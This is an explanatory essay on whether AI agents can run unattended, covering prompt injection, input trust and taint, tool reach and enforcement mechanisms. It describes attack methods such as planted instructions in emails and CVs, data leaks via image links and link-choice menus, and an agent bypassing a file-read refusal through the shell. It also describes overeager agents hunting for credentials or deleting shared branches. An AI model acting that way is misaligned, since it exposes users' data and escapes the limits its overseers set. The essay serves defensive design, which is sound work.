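# When an AI agent may run unattended: input trust, tool access and enforcement

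## AI agents, unattended runs and planted instructions

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers give it tools that let it act and run it in a loop. The tools are functions outside the model that read a file, query a database, send an email or run a command. After each tool call, the model receives the result and chooses what to do next, until the job is done. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

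People increasingly leave AI agents to work alone. Whether that is safe depends partly on what the agents' tools can do and partly on who could have written the text the agents read while they work. Following one agent through a job shows why the authorship of that text matters.

### The agent loop

Suppose a company sets up an agent to answer its customer mail. The agent has a tool that opens the next unread message, a tool that looks up a customer's record, and a tool that sends a reply. A job then runs like this:

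1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model a text made up of the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task.
2. The model produces a structured request: the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Here it requests the next unread message.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, the full body of a customer's mail, to the conversation.
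4. The harness sends the whole conversation, now longer, back to the model. The model requests the customer's record, and the record joins the text in the same way.
5. The model requests a reply to a given address with a given wording, and the harness sends it. When the model produces plain text with no further request, the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the model only makes requests and other code carries them out. Developers can therefore place controls between request and execution, where the harness can refuse a request, hold it for a person to review, or pass it to a second model for a verdict. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, after a refusal the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it is stuck.

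Anthropic notes that the context window, meaning everything the model has in front of it, does not reset between turns, so instructions, requests and results accumulate. An email that the agent opened at nine in the evening can therefore still affect the reply it writes to somebody else at midnight. A session is one continuous run in which everything the agent has read can influence what it does next. Neither pausing nor running out of room ends a session. Resuming after a pause restores the earlier context, and when the text approaches the model's limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. That summary may leave out the user's early instructions but keep something a stranger wrote.

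### Why planted instructions work

Older software had a related problem, called SQL injection, that programmers have largely solved. For decades attackers have typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs have passed those commands to the database, which ran them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. The company's instructions and the customer's mail are both tokens, and the model has no mechanism for keeping them apart.

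Developers label the parts of a model's input as standing instructions, user messages, the model's own earlier output or tool results. They also train the model to rank these sources, so that it uses tool results as information but doesn't take orders from them. But the ranking is learned, and the model can misjudge where a passage came from. In Anthropic's interface, for instance, a tool result reaches the model inside a message from the user's side of the conversation, in a block marked as a tool result, so telling the two apart depends on the model giving that label due weight.

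Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on labels to tell who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifiers could learn only what a label does inside the model. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style didn't match its label. Text that sounded like a user registered inside the model as a user's, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the speaker to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation does not prove that such confusion explains every successful attack, but it is what one would expect if the labels were a weak barrier.

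Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Somebody plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C and *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) both use the stock example of a job applicant whose CV contains a line telling the screening software to recommend him. The model reads the recruiter's trusted request together with the untrusted CV, and the CV ends up deciding the result.

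Early work on such attacks mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) distinguished this direct injection from indirect injection, in which an attacker who never interacts with the system plants text where the system will read it. The routes it listed were a web page that a search retrieves, an email, code in a public repository, a snippet that a user pastes without reading, and text hidden in an image. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot and other systems, and noted that an injection can outlast the session it arrived in if it causes an agent to copy it into long-term memory.

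Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he complains that people have since stretched it to cover users who trick a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, a separate problem he calls jailbreaking. His narrower usage is better for agents, because an employee who talks her own agent into something foolish misuses powers she already had, while a stranger who does so by email gains the use of powers that belong to her. Security engineers call a program that can be exploited in this way a confused deputy. David C thinks language models are inherently prone to this confusion, and that designers can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but he doubts they can remove the flaw.

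Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Companies also cannot rely on wording to spot an attack. An order to ignore all previous instructions is easy to recognise, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. For example, a friendly note saying that the boss wants last month's invoices sent to a new address contains no suspicious phrase, and an honest colleague might send the same instruction.

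### What makes a run unattended

A run is unattended when no person sees or approves an action before it takes effect. People supervise agents in several ways, some of which leave more actions unattended than they appear to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting for each form of supervision.

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This is full supervision if the user reads what they approve, but users accept 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

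Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Anthropic's guide to permission modes describes how the agent first explores by reading files and running commands, then writes a plan. It edits nothing until the user accepts the plan, and she can then either approve each edit or let the agent proceed. If she lets it proceed, she has approved what the agent intends to do, but the agent will read more text as it works, and that text could contain planted instructions that were not in the plan she saw.

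Some setups let people review an agent's work only after it has acted. Claude Code has a mode that applies file edits in the working directory immediately and lets the user review them later. This works fairly well for files because version control can restore them. Companies now use the same approach for overnight runs. Anthropic reports that research agents at Nuro work until morning and hand the engineers finished pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone must accept before they are added. The engineers control what enters the code, but any commands the agents ran overnight have already taken effect. Reviewers can reject a change that is still pending, but if an agent has already sent an email, they can only find out what went wrong.

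The same run can be supervised for one action and unattended for another, so it is worth asking whether a person could have stopped each action.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks actions before they run, in place of a person. This may be a good approval step, but a run in auto mode is still unattended because no person takes part. Such runs are becoming ordinary, as Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

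An unattended run also needs another way to make the decisions a person would have made on the spot. When a script runs Claude Code unattended in its default mode, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up something to approve it. In auto mode, the second model can block an action and let the agent look for a safer alternative. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, an interactive session escalates to the user, while an unattended session terminates.

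### Four causes of a harmful action

Planted instructions are only one way for an unattended run to go wrong. Anthropic's threat model for auto mode lists four causes of dangerous actions. The most common in its examples is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would have allowed. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The second cause is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, where the agent follows planted instructions. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic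 wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluated every model for it. That conclusion needs to be checked again for each new model.

All four could hurt a customer of the company with the mail agent, though only planted instructions require a hostile sender. The agent could promise an unauthorised refund to a man who complains about a late parcel. It could send one customer's order history to another customer with the same name. It could follow instructions planted in a message and send somebody's home address to a stranger. Or the model could use the mail tool for some purpose of its own.

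The trustworthiness of the input therefore matters mainly for prompt injection. It also matters somewhat for honest mistakes, since careless text can mislead an agent just as malicious text can. A UT Austin lecture on agent safety names both accidents and attacks as sources of bad influence, and lists stale files as an example. But an agent that reads only its owner's words can still delete a production database. Limits on what the tools can do prevent a wider range of harm, because an action that the harness blocks does no damage, whatever prompted it.

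### The mail agent

The company wants its mail agent to work nights and weekends without staff reading its replies before it sends them. The agent can open mail, look up any customer's record and send a message to any address, but it cannot run commands or browse the web. These powers are modest by the standards of current agents.

The mail agent is still a difficult case because it has all three ingredients of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: untrusted content, since anybody with an email account can put text in front of the model; private data, in the records; and a way to communicate externally, through the reply tool. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described an automated attack on an assistant with these abilities, and added that a malicious email could spread like a worm if the assistant forwarded it to others. The UT Austin lecture cites a real case, EchoLeak, in which a single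 email made Microsoft's Copilot leak files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses an almost identical "Email-Bot" to show how a spam message could make an agent forward a user's inbox to the sender. Under Meta's rule, the mail agent could not run unsupervised as it stands.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to avoid broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Yet broad instructions of roughly that kind are what make the agent worth having, because an assistant that waits until Monday for a clerk to approve each reply saves the company much less.

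May this agent run unattended as described? If not, what would the company have to change: the mail the agent can read, the records it can open, the addresses it can write to, or the check between a request and a sent message?

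## When an input counts as trusted

Security engineers treat an input as trusted only if everyone who could have written or altered it is trusted. By this standard, the mail agent's standing instructions can be trusted because only the company can write them, but its incoming mail can't be, because strangers can send it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, give the idea a precise form. They can label each piece of data with the set of people who could have written it. Call that set W. When an agent combines two texts x and y, anyone who could have written either could have contributed to the result:

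W(xy) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

An input x is trusted when W(x) ⊆ T, where T is the trusted group. This means that every possible writer of x is in T. The company has to choose T, and a sensible choice is the people whose orders it would want this particular agent to carry out.

The definition depends on who could have written an input because nobody knows, when the agent opens a message, whether its author means harm. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, likewise treats content as untrusted if an outside attacker could have influenced it. A message may also contain text its sender didn't write. Users paste paragraphs from websites into their requests, and Willison warned that attackers could trick them into doing so. The website's author still counts as the writer of a pasted paragraph, even when a trusted user sends it.

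### Accuracy, secrecy and delivery

Trusted text can be wrong, and a stranger's complaint about a late parcel may be true. If a clerk leaves last year's prices in the company's price list, the agent will quote the wrong prices from a trusted source. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record how agents reach their results, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate what influenced a decision from the evidence that supports it. They note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. Provenance concerns influence, so checking the facts in a stranger's email doesn't make the email trusted, since an accurate complaint in the first paragraph can be followed by a planted instruction in the second.

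Secrecy is also separate from trust. Engineers use "integrity" for who could have written data and "confidentiality" for who may read it. Combining texts can add possible writers and reduce the number of permitted readers. Suppose Ana and Ben can read and edit one file, and Ben and Carla another. A text that draws on both files could contain words from any of the three, but only Ben may read it, since only he had access to both. Costa and colleagues label data for both integrity and confidentiality. The company's published returns policy is trusted and public, its payroll file is trusted and private, and a random web page is untrusted and public. The customer emails that the mail agent reads all day are untrusted and private, which is the worst combination.

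A secure channel doesn't make an input trustworthy either. Engineers on the Chromium browser project follow *The Rule Of 2* when they handle data from the internet. It lets them treat an input as trustworthy if they can be certain that it comes from a source they trust and that nobody could have tampered with it on the way. HTTPS protects a page in transit and identifies the site that sent it, but if that site is a forum, an attacker's comment arrives as securely as the rest of the page. Trusted content can also travel over an insecure channel. Chromium's engineers allow this if the software checks the content against its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that reveals any alteration) and the hash came over a trustworthy channel.

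### How one untrusted item taints a session

Everything an agent reads in a session sits in one context, so an untrusted item can affect whatever follows. Kenneth Biba developed rules for this kind of contamination in 1977. Under the strict policy, as described in Purdue University's *Integrity Models*, a program may not read anything of lower integrity than its own. A more permissive policy, the low-water mark, lets the program read anything, but its integrity level then falls to that of the lowest item it has read. It can no longer write to anything above that level. The low-water mark describes the mail agent's situation well, whereas the strict policy would prevent the agent from doing its job.

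When the agent opens its first message from outside the trusted group, the sender becomes a possible writer of every later request in the session, including a request about another customer's order. The agent's earlier steps are unaffected. Nothing the agent reads afterwards can remove the sender from the set of possible writers. Engineers call the mark that records this "taint", and some software applies it automatically while an agent runs.

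The stranger probably has no influence on much of the model's later output. Costa and colleagues still give that output the combined label of everything in the model's context, because they have no precise way to trace influence through a language model. They concede that this may be overcautious. One emerging method identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone, which can justify a better label.

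Untrusted text remains untrusted after an agent rewrites it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agents after a run, explains that conventional taint tracking has trouble here because agents paraphrase, summarise and translate an attacker's text, which may leave no matching string for software to follow. The text can also determine which tool the agent uses next, even if none of its words appear in the request. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds that hostile content can steer an agent's judgement without containing an explicit instruction. For example, a customer might describe his refund as already agreed.

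The low-water mark has a well-known drawback, which Portland State University's *Integrity Policies* (2008) describes as "Everything gets contaminated". The practical remedy is to start a new session. Meta applies its Rule of Two to each session separately and counts a fresh context window as a new session. If the company gave every incoming message its own session, a hostile customer could still influence the reply to his own mail, but he could influence replies to other customers only if something carried over between sessions, such as a saved note.

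### Hard cases

When a company must decide whether an agent may act on a text with nobody watching, it usually helps to ask who could have written the text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on prompt injection attacks, classes the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted. It calls certain other inputs "partially trusted" because most researchers trust them, while some have considered attacks through them. That describes the literature fairly, but it doesn't help the company decide.

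Mail from a known colleague is trusted if the mail system has verified her account and she wrote the whole message. A familiar name in the sender field does not establish either. Meta suggests that an email agent could be restricted to trustworthy senders such as close friends, but their messages may include text written by other people, such as a forwarded complaint, a quoted thread or an attached invoice. Because the agent reads everything in one context, a single forwarded paragraph makes the whole message untrusted.

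Whether a company wiki counts as trusted depends on the agent that reads it. If all staff can edit the wiki, it is trusted for an agent that only answers questions about the holiday calendar. It is untrusted for an agent that can open payroll records, because any employee could edit a page to gain access the company never gave them. The wiki becomes untrusted for both agents if guests can edit it or if software copies customers' tickets into it. The mail agent's customer records need the same scrutiny, because customers may have written parts of them, such as a delivery-notes field filled in through a web form.

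A programmer's repository usually contains code that other people wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* lists user-provided code among the places where its programming agent Codex can encounter untrusted text. The files that she and her trusted colleagues wrote are trusted, but third-party packages are not, including their comments and documentation, which an agent may read along with the code. Pinning a package to a hash ensures that its contents stay the same, but the package becomes trusted only when she or a trusted colleague has reviewed that version. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may start in read-only mode until the user explicitly trusts the working directory. That decision covers the whole folder, so if she trusts a project she has just downloaded from a stranger, she is vouching for code by people she knows nothing about.

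Cached search results are untrusted. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, and the configuration OpenAI itself uses, described in *Running Codex safely*, permits only cached search. OpenAI says the cache reduces exposure to arbitrary live content but tells users to treat the results as untrusted. This advice is right because a stranger still wrote the page. Willison quotes a similar warning about ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests, that planted instructions can still reach the model through cached pages and uploaded files.

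Tool descriptions and skill files, which are written instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task, need more care than web pages because they are supplied for the agent to rely on. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, which is reasonable for tools the company wrote itself. A description or skill from anyone else is trusted only if a person in the trusted group has reviewed the exact version and no outsider can change it afterwards. A description that an outside server sends again each session is therefore not trusted.

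The same caution applies to a tool's description of its own risks. Codex always asks for approval when a tool's description labels an action as destructive. This helps when the tool's author is honest, but a dishonest author can leave out the label. A skill written in good faith can still expose an agent to text from strangers. Snyk's security audit *codex-docs* (2026) flags the skill of that name because it enables live web browsing and the fetching of other people's proposed code changes.

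An agent's saved memory is only as trustworthy as the sessions that produced it. An injection can persist in memory without being copied word for word. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes a Google paper's example of a "fact" that an agent summarised from a malicious document. A new session that loads such a memory is tainted from the start. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of writing these notes. One prompts the model for helpful memories without regard to how far each source deserves trust. The other keeps readable cues about sources in the notes, while the platform holds the authoritative record in its own metadata. A company without such a record should treat the memory as untrusted whenever an earlier session read outside content.

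A summary by another agent that read the web is also untrusted, even if that agent is usually reliable. Willison warned in 2023 that a sufficiently devious injection could make one model's output carry the attack, perhaps in modified form, into the next model. A very narrow answer, such as yes or no, is an exception. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for this month's invoices by giving each file to an isolated model, which returns only whether the file contains an invoice. That answer can't carry an instruction to forward the mailbox. Ordinary software has to reject any other answer, since a hijacked model may ignore a request to be brief. The answer can still be false, so a malicious file may reach the accounts department as a fake invoice.

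### Filtering by author

A company can try to keep untrusted text out of an agent's context. Meta describes a hypothetical internal coding agent that writes and runs code across an organisation's infrastructure with little human intervention. Because the agent can change production systems, Meta would filter everything that enters its context by "author-lineage", which presumably means the record of who wrote and changed each item. People would review and release wrongly blocked material. GitHub applies a related filter to outside content.

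This suits an agent that works mainly with employees' code. Its most visible drawback is false positives. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where even a trusted website mixes its own text with contributions from users. The proposed system hides the whole screen and then reveals only the regions that its rules identify as trusted. If it hides a legitimate button (a false positive), the agent loses some function, but if it reveals an attacker's text (a false negative), the safety guarantee fails. A careful designer will accept many false positives to avoid a few false negatives. In Meta's design, reviewers have to handle the false positives, and a reviewer who releases a text vouches for it in place of its author.

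Filters also check only which account wrote a text, so an attacker with an engineer's stolen password can write text that passes as hers. In most code repositories, the author's name on a change is just a text field unless she has signed the change cryptographically. A commentator who annotated Meta's post thinks author lineage would be very difficult to apply to code because most changes are unsigned. Signatures would stop attackers from forging names, but an attacker who stole an engineer's key could still sign changes as her.

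The same commentator asks how software can tell spam, which is untrusted, from private emails, which are sensitive. He calls this the "BIG problem" with inboxes. Meta's rule lists untrusted input and private data as separate properties, but a private inbox contains both, often in the same message. A personal assistant that ignores strangers will miss emails about new clients and hospital appointments along with the spam. Filtering by author won't work for the company's mail agent, because its job is to handle mail from customers, who are strangers.

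### The objection that nothing is fully trusted

One can object that every session would be tainted before the first message arrives if the model and the harness also counted as untrusted input. In the discussion thread *New prompt injection papers*, a commenter named kloud suggests that a model's weights might count as untrusted. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and outsiders wrote much of the text it learned from. Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* likewise includes malicious instructions in training data among the forms of prompt injection. The harness also depends on software packages that nobody at the company has read in full.

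A label that applies to everything can't help a company distinguish its own instructions from spam, even though the facts behind the objection are correct. In security engineering, calling a component trusted means that the system's safety depends on it, whether or not the component is trustworthy. The label marks a boundary that somebody has chosen. Costa and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the model, the user's messages, the system messages and the tool descriptions are trusted, and they defend against an adversary who tampers with the data that tools fetch.

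Such a boundary is defensible if the company protects what is inside it in other ways, for instance by choosing its model supplier carefully and reviewing the packages it installs. Some inputs are also harder for attackers to reach than others. Anyone can email the company, but an attacker who wants to poison a model's training data has to act long before the agent runs, probably without knowing how the company will use the model. A bank has more reason than a parcel shop to worry about attackers who plan that far ahead, so it should put fewer inputs inside the boundary.

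### Trusted input and bad judgement

An agent that reads only trusted text could still be overeager or make honest mistakes, both of which are in Anthropic's threat model. In an example from the Google paper that Willison discusses, a user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have it. Meta also warns that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges.

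The mail agent could fail in the same way. If a manager tells it to refund last week's late orders, it might refund every order from last week. The company would lose money even though the manager wrote the instruction and staff wrote the order records. A daily cap on what the refund tool can pay out would limit the loss.

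## What an agent can do: from text only to commands and network access

A cap on refunds limits one tool. To decide which other limits an agent needs, a company first has to describe what the agent can do.

### A ladder of reach

Each row of this table adds a power to the rows before it.

| Rung | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | Produce text that a person reads | A model that summarises a page somebody pastes in |
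| 2. Read-only tools | Look things up without changing them | An assistant that searches a company's files |
| 3. Narrow tools | Make changes through tools that each have a fixed effect | The mail agent, which can send a reply |
| 4. Commands, no network | Run shell commands and programs that cannot contact other machines | A coding agent that runs tests in a sealed sandbox |
| 5. Commands and network | Exchange data with outside machines | A coding agent that downloads packages |
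| 6. Commands, network and credentials | Use passwords or keys to act on other systems | An agent that updates a company's live website |

The ladder ranks agents by the range of things they could do, which is only a rough guide to harm. An agent with one narrow tool for paying invoices can lose a company more money than an agent with a shell in an empty sandbox. Private data is not a separate rung because an agent on any rung may hold it.

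On the fourth rung, an agent can run any program it finds or writes, but any damage it does stays inside the sandbox as long as the operating system's limits hold. On the fifth, it can also send out anything it can read and download new programs to run. On the sixth, it can act on other systems in someone's name. The agent that searched for other credentials after a login error was trying to gain sixth-rung powers.

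An execution-free agent cannot run commands or code, but it may read data, produce text and use narrow tools. It can be on any of the first three rungs, and the mail agent is on the third. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page* shows the risk above the third rung. The researcher, Johann Rehberger, started by asking for a summary and got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. An execution-free agent that read the same page might have written a false summary, but it could not have run the code.

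### No tools, read-only and no shell

These descriptions sound alike but rule out different things. A model with no tools can't request anything. It reads what the person running it chooses and returns text. Instructions planted in the input can still distort that text.

A read-only tool leaves what it reads unchanged, but it can still send data outside. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains a standard for connecting models to tools, gives tool authors one label for whether a tool modifies its environment and another for whether it deals with an "open world". A web search, for example, can be read-only and still involve outside machines. If an author leaves the labels blank, the standard assumes that the tool makes destructive changes and reaches outside. Like any description of risk supplied with a tool, the labels can be relied on only if they come from a trusted server.

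An agent without a shell may still be able to send mail or make payments. It may also have an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. An interpreter is equivalent to a shell because a few lines of Python can start any other program. So is a test runner if the agent can edit the tests. A user who lets the agent run `python` without asking, to reduce the number of approval prompts, also lets it do nearly everything else she wanted to approve first.

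According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read and search files freely but holds edits and shell commands for approval. This is a sensible default for preventing accidents, since reading a file can't damage it. But reading brings the file's contents into the session, where they are available to any tool that can send data out.

### Why a shell differs in kind

A narrow tool takes a typed call, made up of the tool's name and a value for each of a few named fields. Suppose the refund tool takes an order number and an amount. The company can permit a refund if the order belongs to the customer who wrote in and the amount is at most £50. The harness checks both values before the tool runs, so the rule lets through exactly the calls the company wants to permit.

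A shell command can express any program, so an agent with shell access may be able to bypass an exact rule that its other tools enforce. In Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, the file-reading tools refused to open files that the project's version control was set to ignore, including one that held passwords. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack in which the agent met that refusal, reasoned that the shell might not apply the same rule, and tried to print the file with a shell command.

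Companies can write rules that match a command's text, but a pattern that looks for the download program `curl` followed by a GitHub address will miss the same request if an option comes before the address. The lecture from UT Austin describes such patterns as guardrails against accidents, and adds that permission rules govern the tool call, not the processes it starts. If the command is `python report.py`, its text doesn't show what the script will do.

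*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even a perfect reading of the command string would fail. An agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub's servers, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. A rule that checks only the string must treat both uploads alike, so it will either block the harmless one or allow the leak.

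A typed upload tool would have part of the same problem, because the file's contents have changed under the same name. The harness would need to record the copy, which would be easy with a typed copy tool because the call names the source and the destination. A shell makes this harder because there are dozens of ways to copy a file, and the harness must first detect that one was used.

Tether, a research system from Google DeepMind, works out what a command does by running it in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds any network traffic at a proxy, a program that sits between the command and the internet. From this record it infers a list of simple actions, in effect typed calls, such as reading, copying or uploading a named file. It applies the company's policy to those actions and then either commits the results or discards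 them.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with other ways of enforcing a policy. The policy language Cedar and its extension Dogwood don't observe what a program does once it runs. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits which paths and network addresses a program can use. Amazon's Strands Box observes effects, but only in its own built-in shell and Python. Tether's developers chose the criteria, so Tether predictably meets all of them. The comparison is still useful because it shows how a system gains exactness by giving up generality. Strands Box can observe what its shell does because the shell is restricted and can't run arbitrary Linux programs.

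In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Those figures cover only runs in which it could trace every action. Even in those runs, Tether only approximates what a command does. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. A search through every folder opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all. These assumptions err on the side of safety, but gaps in tracing can let attacks through. An early version did not account for hard links, which give one file a second name, and an AI attacker got past Tether in 40% of attempts. After two rounds of repairs, that rate fell to zero, but only for the kinds of attack within Tether's scope.

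Another approach is to have the agent run code through something closer to a typed call. Monperrus, a software researcher, built a prototype coding agent with no shell and no Python. To run anything, the agent must write a program in Rust, compile it to WebAssembly (a format for code that runs inside a restricted virtual machine) and make a call that names the program and the directories it may use. The program can't open a network connection or access any other directory, and it stops after a fixed number of instructions, 20 billion by default.

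This agent runs code that it wrote itself, so it is not execution-free and belongs on the fourth rung. But a supervisor does not need to understand the program to reject any call that names a directory outside the project. Monperrus says that the files and directories named in an agent's calls form a complete list of what it could have changed, and that no such list exists for a shell. The agent is less convenient as a result, because it can use small third-party packages but not ones that need a build script or depend on many others.

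Even with typed calls, a tool can do more than its description says, and permitted calls can combine to cause harm. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a file-writing tool that also sends each file's size to a metrics service, which its description omits. The paper also reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku leaked a key by combining two accurately described tools, though no single call broke a rule. The model copied a configuration file containing the key into a new project, then published the project on GitHub as the user had asked.

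A company can also state an exact policy and implement it badly. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* records that Claude Code's web-fetching tool had a list of trusted sites but checked only whether an address started with a trusted name, so anyone could pass the check by registering a longer name with the same beginning. Anthropic fixed the check. It was in a much better position than a company that has to guess every way of phrasing a command, because its policy was right and only one comparison was wrong.

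### Reading that also sends

Network reach is the ability to send data to outside machines by any route, and agents well below the fifth rung often have it. To fetch a web page, an agent must send the page's address to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites routinely log these addresses, so an attacker who gets an agent to add a private value to the end of one can read that value in the log. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background when software loads an image or previews a link.

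Even a text-only agent can send data over the network if the program that displays its replies loads images. The agent can write a link to an image and include data in the link, which the program then sends when it requests the image. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent, a stranger could submit instructions through a sales-enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, its answer included an image link containing customers' email addresses. Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but one of the permitted domains had expired, and the security researchers who demonstrated the attack registered it.

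Willison has collected other routes that look harmless on a list of tools:

- Notion's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so an attacker could have the agent "search" for an address with a client list in it.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, which seems safe because the message goes to somebody entitled to the data. But images in the message could leak links to the user's files when she opened it.
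- Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains. One was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker with an account could have the agent upload files for him to collect.

Anthropic tried to close off such routes in the web-fetch tool used by its Claude models. Under the rule as it stood before July 2026, set out in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation, for example because the user had supplied it or an earlier search or fetch had returned it. Claude could not fetch an address it had made up, so it could not attach a stolen value to one. The same document warned of "residual risk" and suggested turning the tool off where leaks were a concern.

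In July 2026 Ayush Paul reported a loophole in the rule. Willison (2026) explains that the rule let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched, and an attacker could write those pages. Paul's site offered a series of links that stood for letters of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow, and the site could read these details from the requests.

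Claude had not composed any of these addresses. It conveyed the private data by choosing among them, so checking each address separately can't detect the leak. A choice among *n* links can convey up to log₂ *n* bits. With 26 links that is about 4.7 bits, enough for one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten requests. dyb notes in *The Read-Only Lie* that the tool could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to ask for a page. It was read-only in the ordinary sense throughout the attack, since it couldn't submit a form or change anything on a site.

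Anthropic closed the loophole by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. The drawback is that Claude can no longer go from a contents page to a chapter by itself. Claude's choice among search results presumably still conveys a little information, but an attacker has much less control over those results than over their own website.

OpenAI's agents instead load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. The crawler check works well against an address with a private value added to the end, because the crawler will almost never have seen that address. It looks weaker against a menu of links, since an attacker could publish the pages and wait for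 the crawler to find them. OpenAI claims only that a public address is much less likely to contain a user's data, and treats the check as one of several layers of defense.

If an address fails the check, OpenAI's software can warn the user or tell the agent to try another way. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches by its Deep Research agent. In an unattended run, nobody is there to read the warning, so the software has to block the address.

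### When something else acts on the output

Suppose an execution-free coding agent reads a stranger's bug report and writes a patch, which it cannot run itself. If the company's build system automatically compiles and tests every proposed change, the patch will run within minutes, with whatever network access and credentials the build system has. This moves the agent in practice from the third rung, where its own tools place it, to the sixth. Limits on file and network access may not help, because a harmful change to a file that the agent is supposed to edit violates none of them. Sistla and colleagues call this a semantic attack and say that no formal monitor of Tether's kind can prevent it.

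A written file can have the same effect without a build system. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, compares such files to web shells, the small programs intruders leave on a server to get back in. Even with a tool that only writes text to files, an agent that can choose the path can write to the file of commands that a user's terminal runs at startup. Restricting the tool to the project folder is a good exact rule, but project folders also contain build scripts and settings that other programs load. These settings can include Claude Code's permissions, which Anthropic lets developers store with the project. An agent that could edit them might widen its own permissions for the next session.

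Dehghantanha recommends treating a model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything executes it. This is sound advice for commands and patches, but it is harder to apply to prose, because software can't tell whether the prose is true and a person may act on it.

An execution-free agent can still write a false summary, such as one that omits a contract's most important clause. People often read a summary because they don't have time for the original, so they are unlikely to notice the error. The agent can also produce a biased ranking. For example, a line planted in one job applicant's CV can keep another applicant from getting an interview, and the recruiter may never open the second applicant's CV. Blocking every route out of the agent's environment would not prevent these harms. OpenAI likewise says that planted text can still affect the accuracy of an answer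 in Lockdown Mode.

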